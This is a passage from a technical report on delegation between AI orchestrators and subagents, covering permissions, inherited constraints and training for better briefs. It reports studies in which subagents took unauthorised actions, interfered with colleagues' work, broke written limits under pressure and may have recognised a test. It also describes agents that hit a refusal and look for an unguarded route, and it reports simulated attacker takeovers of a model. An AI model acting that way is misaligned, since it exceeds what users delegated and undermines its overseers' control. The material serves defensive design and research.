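Some people would say that this argument treats subagents as more literal than they are. A competent contractor hired to fix a web page doesn't need to be told that the customer records are off limits. No list of prohibitions can be complete, and a subagent that recognises sensible limits would also respect the ones the orchestrator never thought of.

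Better subagents do seem to prevent many of the unauthorised actions that missing limits would otherwise allow. In the version of Kanchi's security simulation where Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 interfered in 9 of 10 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 interfered in none, even though interfering would have been advantageous. However, zero in ten runs is consistent with a true rate as high as about 26%, and Kanchi warns that Opus 5.5 may have recognised the situation as a test. Xu and colleagues found that a strong lead agent with weaker workers carried out reserved actions in 12.5% of tasks, against 0.6% when the workers were as strong as the lead.

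However, a model that can judge whether a proposed action is authorised may still fail to ask permission when it chooses its own actions. Pochampally showed ten models short scenarios with a proposed action and asked whether to go ahead. When the user had asked only for a review of the calendar and the proposed action was to move a meeting, the models held back. Across such cases, they approved an action 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user's request for it was removed. Pochampally then gave the models the scenarios as tasks, with tools and without showing them the proposed action. Every model stopped to ask the user less often than it had when judging, and one fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of that drop may be harmless, since a model choosing its own action can pick one that needs no permission. But a subagent also chooses its own actions, so it has to notice for itself when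 one needs approval. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found in *Delegated Misalignment* that splitting a request between agents can weaken models' safety behaviour, though not in every model they tested.

"Sensible limits" are also less obvious than the objection assumes. Pochampally asked three people to label the same scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79 of 156. In 8 of the 12 cases where the user hadn't asked for the action, the majority still thought the agent should go ahead. If people disagree about what a request implies, a subagent can't reliably infer what a particular user had in mind.

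About 88% of the newer Claude models' refusals cited harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned that the other incident wasn't theirs. A subagent that avoids harmful actions would probably refuse to sabotage a colleague, but if it doesn't know that the user wants a supplier left alone, it might see nothing wrong with emailing that supplier.

Training can't supply that knowledge, because a subagent that gets the same brief for two users can't tell them apart. Caution also has drawbacks. If a second developer had asked for the stored dates to be fixed too, a cautious subagent would leave that repair half done, or at best stop to report something the orchestrator already knew.

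Writing the limit down takes little effort by comparison, and models mostly obey it. When Pochampally gave three of the models written rules that settled each case, they made the right choice 97.3% to 100% of the time, with equal weight given to cases where they should act and cases where they shouldn't. Kanchi's lower rows show that models can still break a written limit under pressure. The evidence supports relying on a good subagent for the limits any careful worker would recognise, and writing into the brief the ones that only this user could have set.

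## Written limits, enforced permissions and the authority of a brief

A user's limit can be a sentence in the subagent's brief or a software rule that blocks the forbidden action. Models mostly obey the sentence, but Kanchi's agents broke a written assignment under pressure, and an orchestrator can leave the limit out of the brief. A software rule works whether or not the subagent has read the limit. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, argues that writing "always ask before deleting" in a prompt is no substitute for an approval step that a program enforces, because a model can ignore the prompt. Soldani separates four layers of control in Claude Code. Instructions are advisory, while permission rules, the sandbox (which restricts what a program can reach) and operating-system isolation are enforced.

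This is a good argument for moving limits out of the brief, but only where software can recognise the forbidden action.

### How permissions narrow along a chain

In Muruaga's design, each agent has a scope $S = (R, A, D, X)$. $R$ is the set of resources it may touch, $A$ the types of action it may take, $D$ the classes of data it may handle, and $X$ the pairs of actions it may not combine. When one agent delegates to another, the new agent gets the overlap of its parent's scope and its own role's scope, and every prohibition in either one still applies:

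$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{parent}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{parent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}.$$

$A$ and $D$ narrow in the same way as $R$.

Ordinary software computes the overlap, so no model can argue its way to a wider one. Suppose the developer at the online shop can read, edit and send, and can reach the code, the order database and the support mailbox. Three delegations might then go like this:

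| Step | What the new agent's role allows | Scope it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Developer starts the orchestrator | read, edit, run; code, order database, build server | read, edit; code, order database |
| Orchestrator starts a repair subagent | read, edit, run; code, build server | read, edit; code |
| Repair subagent starts a reviewer | read; code, order database | read; code |

The orchestrator's role includes access to the build server, but the developer has no access to it, so the orchestrator gets none. The reviewer's role includes access to the order database, but its parent has none, so the reviewer doesn't get it either. With these scopes, the repair subagent couldn't have changed the stored delivery dates, whatever its brief left out.

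Muruaga proves that the reach of an agent's actions can't grow along such a chain, but it can stay the same. If the repair role had included the database, the second step would have removed nothing. $R$ and $A$ are also separate lists, so an agent that may edit and may reach the database may edit the database. Letting it edit the code but only read the database requires filling in an optional map of which actions go with which resources.

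The set $X$ covers harm that takes two steps. An agent that may read confidential files and may send email outside the company can leak the files without breaking either permission. Muruaga's software records what all the agents do in a session and blocks any action that would complete a prohibited pair. Two subagents therefore can't evade the rule by each taking one step, but someone can evade it by spreading the steps over two sessions. The list of pairs also has to be complete. In one set of 544 simulated data thefts, the full list stopped all of them, but removing a single pair let 39.9% through.

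### Inheriting the orchestrator's constraints

Some rules are conditions that a program has to evaluate, such as "no purchase above 5,000 dollars without finance approval". *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for enforcing such rules while agents run. It distinguishes hard constraints, which no action may break, from soft constraints and from constraints that send the decision to a person.

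Besanson uses the term "constraint laundering" for an agent that gets round a hard constraint by passing the work to an agent that isn't bound by it. An orchestrator could do this by accident. For example, it might be instructed that nobody may contact the vendors, then ask an outreach subagent to "confirm the data location with Cedar", one of those vendors. SARC guards against this by making the subagent inherit the orchestrator's hard constraints along with the task.

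Inheritance fails if the subagent lacks the information to apply the rule. Suppose an orchestrator may spend 10,000 dollars in total and sends out three subagents, each to buy one item for 4,000. Each purchase looks acceptable to the subagent making it, but together they cost 12,000. When a subagent can't evaluate a hard constraint, SARC still requires the check and moves it to whichever agent with the necessary information is nearest the action. Here the orchestrator has to check the total before it sends the subagents out.

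A subagent's tools can also have more authority than the agent that called the subagent. If a payment system checks only the subagent's login, it will accept a payment that the orchestrator had no right to make. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), identifies this as the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the original requester may not have. Besanson requires tools to act under the authority that everyone in the chain shares, and requires the workflow to stop if they share none.

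The evidence for SARC is thin. Besanson simulated one procurement task with 50 random seeds and found no hard-constraint violations when the checks were exact, a result the design nearly guarantees. When he made the checks less reliable, violations rose with the error. Even a reliable check won't stop a kind of harm it isn't designed to detect. Besanson presents the simulation as a test of the mechanism, not as an estimate of performance in a real company.

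Muruaga's evidence is better, though also synthetic. He took normal runs of an agent in four simulated workplaces and inserted an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate a complete takeover of the model. The software stopped every attempt to send data or money out. Attempts to destroy something succeeded in 4.0% of runs, down from 38.6% without the software, and attempts to manipulate records succeeded in 12.1%, down from 90.5%.

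### What permissions cannot express

In Muruaga's results, 18 attacks still got through, and 14 of them used the same type of action as the user's real task. Twelve of those 14 created a calendar event. The software could check whether the agent was allowed to write to the calendar, but not whether the user wanted the event. In a separate set of simulated attacks that each needed only one harmful action, 60.4% succeeded. Muruaga accepts this as a limitation of the method, which restricts the authority an agent can use but doesn't judge whether a permitted action is the right one.

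The purpose of an action often can't be inferred from the action alone. The same database command can correct a wrong delivery date or overwrite one that the warehouse has already corrected. A program could protect the 300 hand-corrected orders only if someone had specified which ones they were.

A harness also can't enforce a requirement that evidence be sufficient. It can stop a subagent after 20 searches, but it can't determine whether the evidence about the fourth vendor is good enough for the lawyers to rely on. It can't enforce taste either. Besanson generally regards prompts as too weak to enforce anything important, but considers them appropriate for preferences about style and tone.

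Some actions are usually acceptable but unwanted in a particular situation. A purchasing agent has to be able to email suppliers, yet the user may want it to leave one supplier alone this week because of a negotiation. Software could block that address, but someone has to notice the user's remark and turn it into a rule. If that is the orchestrator's job, it can forget to create the rule as easily as it can forget to mention the limit in the brief. Muruaga avoids this problem by having the person who starts the session declare its purpose and any forbidden resources in advance, though that declaration won't include a limit the user first mentions an hour later.

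Strict permissions also interfere with legitimate work. Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack. With the software on, the agent's completion rate on the user's tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve the actions that needed approval. A developer who tries to prevent every unwanted action through permissions will see a larger drop.

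Limits should be enforced whenever a program can detect the forbidden action, while the brief should cover purpose, sufficiency, taste and the exceptions that apply only to this job. Enforced limits should go into the brief too, because a subagent that meets an unexplained refusal may look for another route to the same result. Besanson describes agents finding an unguarded path as the typical failure of rules written into workflow code. The brief can also state what to do instead of the forbidden action, such as leaving the older orders alone and reporting them, which a subagent can't learn from a blocked database command.

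### What Claude Code and Codex enforce

The documentation for the two coding products shows how far current permissions follow the narrowing rule.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Where a subagent starts | the main conversation's permission mode and most of its tools | the parent's sandbox policy |
| How a developer narrows it | allowed and denied tools, a permission mode, a script that checks each call | a sandbox setting such as read-only |
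| What overrides the narrower setting | a main conversation that accepts edits, skips prompts or uses automatic review | sandbox and approval choices the user makes during the session |
| If the subagent needs the user | it can trigger a permission prompt in some modes, but has no tool for asking questions | an approval request appears, labelled with its source |

In both products, a subagent inherits roughly its parent's access unless a developer has defined a narrower role. The user can unintentionally override that role. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code subagent defined as read-only through its permission mode runs without permission prompts if the main conversation does. Codex reapplies the user's live permission choices to each new subagent "even if the selected custom agent file sets different defaults". A reviewer subagent defined as read-only could therefore start with more access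 than its author intended.

Claude Code also departs from the narrowing rule in the other direction, because a subagent can have more authority than the main conversation. A developer can connect a subagent to outside tools that the main conversation doesn't have. If the main conversation asks before each edit, a subagent's file can still let that subagent edit without asking. The extra authority comes from whoever wrote the file, so it may be legitimate. But an orchestrator in such a product can cause actions it couldn't take itself, which Muruaga's overlap and Besanson's inherited constraints are meant to prevent.

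In Claude Code, the closest equivalent to an inherited hard constraint is a deny rule in the settings. A rule that blocks the command for publishing code, for example, applies to the main conversation and every subagent. Narrower restrictions can leave gaps. One of Anthropic's sample subagents, "no-writes", lacks the two file-editing tools but can still change files through the command line. Another sample uses a script to keep a subagent from changing a database by checking each command for words such as UPDATE and DELETE. The script would miss a command that runs a Python file containing the update. For the shop's production database, a read-only login would be safer than either approach.

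Codex backs written limits with technical ones. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent runs with network access off by default, and when it runs locally, the operating system typically confines it to the current workspace. A subagent with those defaults couldn't email a supplier from the command line, even if the brief didn't forbid it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that an approval policy determines when Codex must ask to go beyond the sandbox. An optional mode approves some of those requests automatically.

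OpenAI's sample agents mix enforced and written limits. A setting makes the code reviewer read-only. The agent that reproduces faults in a browser can write to the workspace, and only its instructions tell it not to edit application code.

A user's rule can reach a subagent through the project file without being in the brief, but Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan subagents start without that file, to save time and money. For most limits the danger is small, because these subagents can't use the editing tools. They can still read files, though, so the orchestrator has to put a rule such as "do not open the customer exports" in the brief, or the developer has to enforce it.

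### What a brief can authorise

A brief directs a subagent but doesn't give it permissions. Under Anthropic's constitution, a Claude orchestrator acts as the subagent's operator or user when it writes the brief. In a system that enforces permissions, an orchestrator that can't publish a release can't authorise a subagent to do so by writing "you may publish the release". Muruaga's design treats all natural-language instructions as data, whoever wrote them, and lets only the signed session record authorise an action.

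The harder case is an action that the software allows but the user never asked for. The developer's settings file contained the production password, so the orchestrator could have ordered the database update in a brief and passed every permission check. Surapani and colleagues trace legitimate authority to the human at the start of the chain, whose delegation should limit every later action. On that view, the brief would still have exceeded the orchestrator's authority, because the orchestrator acts for the user and can't enlarge the request.

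A brief that says "The user has approved this deletion" only reports an approval, and the subagent can't check it. In Muruaga's design, an approval for a high-impact action is a single-use token tied to the exact action, its details and the session, so a token for cancelling one order won't cancel another. A program can verify the token without relying on the orchestrator's account. A permission prompt in a coding product does something similar, provided the user reads the command before accepting it.

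Subagents take instructions from the orchestrator and can't consult its conversation with the user, so the orchestrator has to pass on the user's limits, describe accurately what the user asked for and approved, and mark which details are its own guesses. It also shouldn't ask a subagent to do anything the orchestrator knows it is forbidden to do itself.

A subagent with an unclear brief has to judge how much to decide on its own. The Chain of Command in OpenAI's Model Spec, which ranks instructions, also covers incomplete ones. OpenAI expects a model acting as an agent to fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling real-world effects. This suggests that a subagent should choose its own search terms and decide which files to read first, but should not contact a vendor or change stored records on a guess.

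A brief that goes beyond the user's request is harder to deal with, because the subagent usually has nothing to compare it with. If the harness passes on the user's original words, or the project file forbids the action, the subagent can notice the conflict, and it should then do the part that is clearly allowed and report the rest. Otherwise, the check has to come from something with access to the original request, as in the experiment where Xu and colleagues compared each pending action with that request.

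Even a subagent that notices the problem has few ways to raise it. Claude Code prompts the user to decide whether a command may run, but not whether it is what they meant, and a user who sees a plausible database command may simply accept it. In Codex, an action that needs approval fails if nobody is available to approve it, and the error goes back to the parent.

### Who answers for the harm

Ranking instructions by authority determines which one a model should follow, but not who is accountable for the result. Surapani and colleagues assign operational responsibility to the organisation that deploys the agent, since it chooses the model and tools and supplies the credentials. They also say people should be able to trace a consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably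 manage all three. Soldani lists "who is accountable when an agent acts" among the questions an organisation should decide when adopting such a tool.

On this view, the deploying organisation, rather than a model, remains responsible when a brief is vague, but a vague brief affects what the organisation should fix. In the database example, it should fix both the orchestrator's briefs and the harness, which had left the production password accessible to the subagent.

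Finding this out later depends on the records. Besanson wants each log entry to record the chain of people and agents behind the action, the agent that chose it, the agent that carried it out, the tool used, the authority in force, and the constraints checked and their results. He also wants the orchestrator's log to keep each subagent's entries in full, because a summary such as "the agent decided" hides who acted for whom.

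Even this log could mislead an investigator about the database update. The subagent chose the update and ran it, so the log would list the subagent for both. It would show no violated constraint, because nobody had turned the developer's rule into one. An investigator could find the omission only by comparing the developer's message with the full text of the brief, so a harness should keep both if its records may be needed to explain an accident.

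## Teaching delegation from selected examples

Software can enforce some of a user's limits, but a subagent learns the purpose of its work and any one-off exceptions from the orchestrator's brief. Developers can ask for good briefs in the harness, or they can fine-tune a model on transcripts in which another model delegated well. The second approach depends on how they identify good delegation. SearchSwarm, the most fully documented attempt, selected transcripts mainly by whether the final answer was right.

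### How SearchSwarm made its examples

Ordinary text rarely shows one agent instructing another, so models have few examples of delegation to learn from. To produce examples, Lan and colleagues wrote a harness that pushes a model to delegate, ran it on research questions, and kept the transcripts that passed a filter.

The harness instructs the orchestrator to treat each subagent as a collaborator new to the investigation. A brief must say what to investigate, what evidence would help and what to return. It must also explain why the subtask matters to the larger question, what the orchestrator has established, what remains uncertain, and which leads it has tried or ruled out. The brief must keep guesses, confirmed facts and open gaps separate. The description of the delegation tool repeats these rules. Lan and colleagues wrote them because subagents given only a bare task searched aimlessly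 or reinvestigated settled facts. The rules require a clear division of labour but not a stopping condition or a list of forbidden actions, so they do more to make briefs complete than to make them bounded.

The researchers took questions from two public collections of hard search problems and ran them in two set-ups. In the first, one model served as both orchestrator and subagent, and they kept the transcripts from both roles. In the second, a stronger model directed weaker subagents, and they kept only the orchestrator's transcripts. They reasoned that unreliable reports from weaker subagents would force the orchestrator to divide the work more deliberately and check results more strictly. But weaker subagents may also need more steps spelled out, so these transcripts could teach the over-prescription that Yan saw in Cognition's managers. The researchers mixed the two sets of transcripts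 and gave no separate score for either.

The researchers kept an orchestrator's transcript only if its final answer was correct, and a subagent's transcript only if the orchestrator's had passed. They also removed some very short subagent runs and any transcripts with repeated identical tool calls, invented citations or attempts to reach the web through the Python tool. They kept runs in which the harness had forced an answer near the context limit, so that the model would practise finishing near the limit. None of these criteria concerned the content of the briefs that orchestrators wrote for subagents.

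The fine-tuning then trained one set of weights on both roles' transcripts, with the text that each role received left out of the loss.

### What the fine-tuned model gained

The main base model was Tongyi DeepResearch, an open 30-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained to research questions on the web. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly before and after the extra training.

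| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 68.1 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| GAIA | 70.9 | 82.5 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 75.0 | 80.8 |

Lan and colleagues also ran the base model, without fine-tuning, in their harness with all its delegation instructions. The model never called a subagent, so they reused its published scores for that condition. After fine-tuning, subagent calls made up more than 70% of the orchestrator's tool calls on BrowseComp. On GAIA, the orchestrator seldom searched (11.1% of its calls) but often opened web pages itself (26.4%), mostly to check sources that subagents had cited.

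For this model, then, examples produced a behaviour that instructions had failed to produce. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes similar trouble in a different harness, which untrained models generally used poorly. Its remedy was to fine-tune a model on one fixed way of dividing a long text. Each agent above the bottom level delegates half of its range, the agents at the bottom read one chunk each, and their counts travel back up. A bottom agent owns whatever data starts in its range, so an item that straddles two chunks has one owner. Here the scope of every subtask follows from a rule, and no filter has to find examples with good boundaries. This works because the researchers knew in advance how to divide the text, which an orchestrator facing a motorway riddle doesn't. (A later stage of reinforcement learning weakened the model, which settled on simpler strategies.)

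SearchSwarm clearly shows that training can get a model to start delegating, but it gives less evidence about the quality of the briefs. The base model wrote none, so there were no earlier briefs to compare with those it wrote after training, and the researchers didn't grade the later ones.

### How much of the gain comes from better briefs

The best evidence on the wording comes from a separate test without any training. Lan and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, on 200 BrowseComp questions. It scored 47.7 with no way to delegate, 50.0 with a delegation tool that had only a description of its parameters, and 57.7 in the full harness. On 200 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 3.5 points, so the 2.3-point gain from the bare tool could be noise, but the further 7.7 points from the rest of the harness probably reflect a real improvement.

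The full harness includes much more than the rules for briefs. It also includes instructions for the orchestrator to delegate often and to check reports before relying on them, and it requires subagents to cite sources. Another instruction is to compare candidate answers side by side and keep going until one satisfies every clue, because each question has exactly one right answer. That last instruction could raise a BrowseComp score without any subagents. DeepSeek also delegated more often in the full harness, so it probably did more searching in total. Removing only the briefing rules would have isolated their effect, but Lan and colleagues didn't test that version.

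The filter probably did little to select good briefs. Suppose a share $g$ of the unfiltered transcripts contain good briefs, and that a run ends in a right answer with probability $a$ if its briefs are good and $b$ if they are poor. Among the transcripts that pass the filter, the share with good briefs is

$$\frac{g\,a}{g\,a + (1-g)\,b}.$$

If half the transcripts had good briefs, and briefs explained the whole difference between the two DeepSeek scores, 0.577 and 0.5, filtering for correct answers would raise the share of good briefs from 50% to 54%. If poor briefs led to a correct answer only one time in ten, the filter would raise it to 85%. Filtering on answers selects strongly for good briefs only where bad ones usually lead to wrong answers, and a capable subagent often succeeds with a mediocre brief. SearchSwarm's briefs are therefore likely to be about as good as the harness made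 them before the filter.

The paper's showcase example has this weakness. In the motorway run, the brief about the contractors omitted why the answer mattered, which leads the orchestrator had ruled out, and which of its statements were confirmed. The brief broke several of the harness's rules, but a filter on answers would keep it because the run ended correctly. The same transcript contains the orchestrator's wrong recollections about where the railway began. The loss includes every word the model wrote, so a model trained on this transcript would learn to reproduce those recollections as well as the flawed brief.

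Selecting transcripts for correct answers may also favour easy questions. In SearchSwarm's tests on BrowseComp, runs with a right answer mostly used three to five subagents, while runs with a wrong one often used many more. If the training transcripts followed the same pattern, they included few long investigations in which the orchestrator had to recover from several failed briefs. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a model for complex professional work, describes a filter that gives priority to conduct, removing transcripts with invalid tool calls, ignored results or unfinished work. It can reject a run that reached the right answer while ignoring a tool's output, but it would not catch a vague brief.

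Part of the gain did not come from delegation. With subagents switched off, the fine-tuned model scored 52.0 on the 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 43.5 for the base model, and 53.3 compared with 46.5 on the Chinese version. These gains are about a third of the full improvement on BrowseComp and a quarter on the Chinese version. Lan and colleagues attribute them to habits such as breaking a question into parts and tracking progress, which also help a model working alone.

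The result for their second base model supports this reading. Qwen3-30B, which had no special training in web research, scored 66.5 on the 200 questions after they fine-tuned it on the same examples. The examples must have taught it a good deal about searching as well as delegating. The paper gives no score for Qwen3-30B before fine-tuning, so the size of its gain is unknown.

The remaining two-thirds came from a system that could use many subagents, each with its own context window, so it reflects extra reading as well as better briefs. Good delegation is apparently not the only way to score about 68 on BrowseComp. Another model of the same size, MiroThinker-1.7-mini, scored 67.9 with a method that Lan and colleagues group with summarising or discarding old material.

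SearchSwarm's examples also couldn't have taught the model to pass on a user's restrictions, such as an instruction not to contact a supplier. The training questions were short factual puzzles with no such restrictions, and the subagents could only search, read and calculate. An orchestrator that always dropped restrictions would therefore have passed the filter as often as one that always kept them.

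### Copying a stronger orchestrator

Ruan and colleagues isolated the orchestrator's effect more cleanly. In AOrchestra, the orchestrator does none of the work itself. They changed only the orchestrator and kept Gemini-3-Flash as the subagent, so better searching by subagents can't explain the gain.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 57.0% of GAIA's 165 questions correctly as the orchestrator. It was then fine-tuned on about 2,000 transcripts of Gemini-3-Flash orchestrating generated practice tasks, to reproduce that model's decisions. Each decision was either a call to a subagent, with its instruction, context and tools, or a final answer. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score to 68.5%, from 94 correct answers to 113. This closed half the gap to Gemini-3-Flash, which answered 132 correctly as the orchestrator.

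The average cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68 because the fine-tuned orchestrator made 56% more attempts. Dividing cost by accuracy gives about $0.63 per right answer before training and $0.99 after, and the latter equals the figure with Gemini-3-Flash as orchestrator. The small model may have learned to write better instructions, or it may mainly have learned to keep trying after a disappointing first report. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gain to stronger problem-solving on long tasks and don't separate these two explanations. The test is also lenient on poor instructions, because their GAIA subagents see the user's original question.

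The result has held up in work by other researchers. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a newer small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the orchestrator in AOrchestra, Orchestra-o1 and their own POrchestra, in which a subagent can pause to ask the orchestrator for a change of task, information, tools or budget. They tested all three systems on GAIA and on GAIA2, where the situation changes while the agent works, for example when somebody replies to an email.

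| System | GAIA before | GAIA after | GAIA2 before | GAIA2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra-o1 | 60.0 | 64.2 | 13.3 | 28.9 |
| AOrchestra | 63.0 | 70.1 | 29.7 | 39.1 |
| POrchestra | 67.5 | 72.4 | 29.7 | 43.8 |

Fine-tuning helped in all six comparisons. The gains were modest on GAIA, between 7 and 12 questions out of 165, and larger on GAIA2. AOrchestra's largest gain was on tasks whose requirements change along the way, where success rose from 3.1% to 26.0%. An orchestrator does well on those tasks by noticing a change and delegating again, which is a different skill from writing a complete brief at the start.

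### Rewriting the instructions instead of the weights

A developer can also use transcripts to revise an orchestrator's instructions without training the model. In a second experiment, Ruan and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrite the orchestrator's standing instructions over five rounds. In each round, the system produced six transcripts using the current instructions. Claude read summaries of the transcripts, along with the success rate and total cost, and proposed a new version. The version with the best balance of accuracy and cost became the starting point for the next round.

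The orchestrator in this experiment was Gemini-3-Flash, which could choose among several models for each subagent. With the rewritten instructions, accuracy on GAIA rose from 72.1% to 75.2% and the average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The accuracy gain is five questions, which chance could easily produce. The 18.5% fall in cost is the more useful result, and the procedure was meant to find savings like this. Claude was asked to improve the choice of models, the decision when to delegate, and the balance of cost and performance, but the request didn't mention the content of a brief.

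*Partial Routing* (2026) also derives guidance from past runs, but from runs in which one agent worked alone. It labels each step as one of several recurring kinds of subtask, such as planning, implementation or verification. The guidance then specifies which kinds the lead agent should delegate, which it should keep and which it should decide case by case. Every brief states the objective, the relevant files, the constraints and the acceptance criteria, and the tuning concerns which work to delegate.

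The same approach could target briefs. Claude could have read the briefs alongside the reports that came back and proposed rules such as "mark guesses as guesses". Whether such rules would help is an open question, but testing them would take far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

### Orchestrators for coding

Most of these examples come from research questions with short answers. Coding subagents change files, and their work has to fit together, so a habit that helps with web research may not carry over to coding. Fine-tuning research on coding has mostly trained single agents. *SWE-Lego* (2026), for instance, reports that an open model with 32 billion parameters fixed 52.6% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Verified after supervised fine-tuning alone. No published study appears to train an orchestrator to brief subagents on repairing or extending software.

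The closest work is *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen3.6-27B in a coding harness on long research-programming tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. One task asks the agent to test a share-trading strategy on past prices and estimate how much money it could handle.

The model begins by writing a workflow for each task. The workflow lists the subagents, the role and instructions for each, and the order of the calls. It also gives each subagent an "output contract" that states what it must return. The model follows the workflow, compares the result with its best earlier one and revises the plan. The researchers tell it to concentrate on the contracts and the order more than on the roles and instructions. After the search, the model runs the best workflow several times and judges the finished work in a tournament.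 The transcripts of the winning runs become training data with the workflow removed, so that the model learns to organise the work as if it had received the plan.

Removing the workflow makes this a harder test than SearchSwarm's, whose fine-tuned model still receives the full rules for briefs whenever it runs. If a model delegates well only when given the rules, training has taught it to follow them, whereas Lee and colleagues wanted the model to delegate well without them.

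After one cycle, the fine-tuned model's work beat the base model's in 68.3% of comparisons. A second model, trained on about 1.4 times as much text from transcripts of a single agent, won 64.0%. The four-point difference is small, and the training data came from only eight tasks. The fine-tuned model also learned subagent work as well as orchestration from its examples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the briefs. Across four research benchmarks, two cycles of the method raised the score per output token by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. That range excludes SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which Lee and colleagues also tested and which are closer to ordinary programming.

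### Training on pairs of good and bad briefs

Supervised fine-tuning has no way to mark something as bad. It raises the probability of everything in the chosen transcripts, including their faults. Direct preference optimisation instead uses pairs, in which one response is better than the other. For briefs, each pair would share the same history $H$ and contain a good brief $b^+$ and a bad one $b^-$, and the quantity to minimise would be

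$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[r_\theta(H, b^+) - r_\theta(H, b^-)\big]\Big), \qquad r_\theta(H, b) = \log \pi_\theta(b \mid H) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid H).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, so $r_\theta$ measures how much more probable training has made a brief. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a given difference counts. The loss falls as $r_\theta$ for the good brief rises relative to $r_\theta$ for the bad one. If two briefs for the vendor search are identical except that one ends with "do not contact a vendor", the shared text cancels, and the loss depends only on how likely the model is to write the restriction rather than stop.

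No published study appears to train an orchestrator on such pairs, but two have used the method for related decisions. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trains an agent to decide whether to load a skill, a set of instructions for a particular job. It copies a run at the moment of decision, forces one copy to use the skill and the other to go without, and prefers the copy that does better by a rule combining outcome and efficiency. An orchestrator's run could be copied in the same way when it is about to write a brief. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares better and worse plans, each a sequence of subtasks for a reinforcement-learning agent to carry out in order. Because that agent is not a language model, the study provides little evidence about how much a language model needs to be told in a brief.

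Feng and colleagues come closest to correcting a bad brief directly. In one of their runs, the user wanted to save every loft apartment in the postal code with the lowest property crime rate. The orchestrator had already looked up 18 of the 30 postal codes. It delegated the other 12 and the final comparison, but wrote in its brief only that many rates had "been queried", without giving the figures. The subagent found that the lowest of its 12 rates was 12.17, couldn't compare this with the other 18, and paused to ask. The orchestrator sent all 30 rates, including one of 3.44, and the subagent saved the right apartment.

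That run succeeded, so a filter on correct answers would keep the faulty brief as a training example. Feng and colleagues instead have a model review the run and judge whether the orchestrator's decision caused the problem. If it did, the reviewing model writes a hint, here to include the earlier rates in the brief. The training procedure then gives the model the orchestrator's original situation with and without the hint, and adjusts the weights so that its behavior without the hint becomes more like its behavior with it. The model writes the better brief when given the hint, so nobody else has to.

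The method can also learn from failures, which a filter for correct answers would discard. In another run, the orchestrator told a subagent that the website it wanted was probably academic-writing.org. The address belonged to an essay-writing service, the subagent wasted its searches there, and the task timed out. The hint was to avoid giving unverified addresses and to search by the article's title instead. Stojanovska and colleagues found similar wrong guesses in briefs about new books.

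Feng and colleagues combined the hints with an outcome reward, which raised the score of POrchestra's small orchestrator from 72.4% to 77.9% on GAIA and from 43.8% to 49.2% on GAIA2. With the reward alone, it reached 76.1% and 46.1%, so the hints added about two points on GAIA and three on GAIA2. Some hints concerned the choice of tools or changes made while a subagent was working, so the gain from the wording of briefs is smaller still.

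The hints also start from problems that appear in a subagent's feedback. The subagent asked for the missing crime rates because it couldn't finish without them. But a subagent whose brief left out "do not contact a vendor" could email all four vendors, get its answers and report success. The model that writes the hints also sees the orchestrator's side of the run, so it could in principle notice the omission, but nothing in the subagent's feedback would point to it.

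## Training delegation from final results

A developer can train an orchestrator without examples of good briefs, given tasks with known answers. An outcome reward makes the choices in successful attempts more likely, including the wording of every brief. As with SearchSwarm's filter, how much the model learns about briefs depends on how often a better brief changes the final answer.

### How the reward reaches a brief

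Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, describe a run in which a user asked for the total number of extras (runs that count for the team but for no batter) in a 1980s cricket match. The user identified the match only by an unusual dismissal, three players out without scoring, three players run out, and a few facts about the toss and the result. The orchestrator picked five candidate matches and gave each of five subagents one match and the same checklist of facts to find in the scorecard. Their reports ruled out four matches. The orchestrator rechecked the fifth, between Pakistan and England in Karachi in November 1987, added 20 extras to 14 and correctly answered 34.

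These briefs were good because each named a single match, none overlapped, and the shared checklist made the reports easy to compare. But if the orchestrator had added 20 and 14 and got 44, the answer would have been wrong, and an outcome reward would have scored the whole run 0.

The training procedure compares that run with other attempts at the same question. If the model makes $K$ attempts and attempt $j$ has reward $R_j$, its advantage is

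$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}.$$

The advantage replaces the plain reward in the weight update, so it applies to every token the model wrote in the attempt. Suppose four attempts have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the attempt with the wrong sum is one of the two failures, every token the orchestrator wrote in it gets −1, which makes the five good briefs less probable along with the wrong sum. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update.

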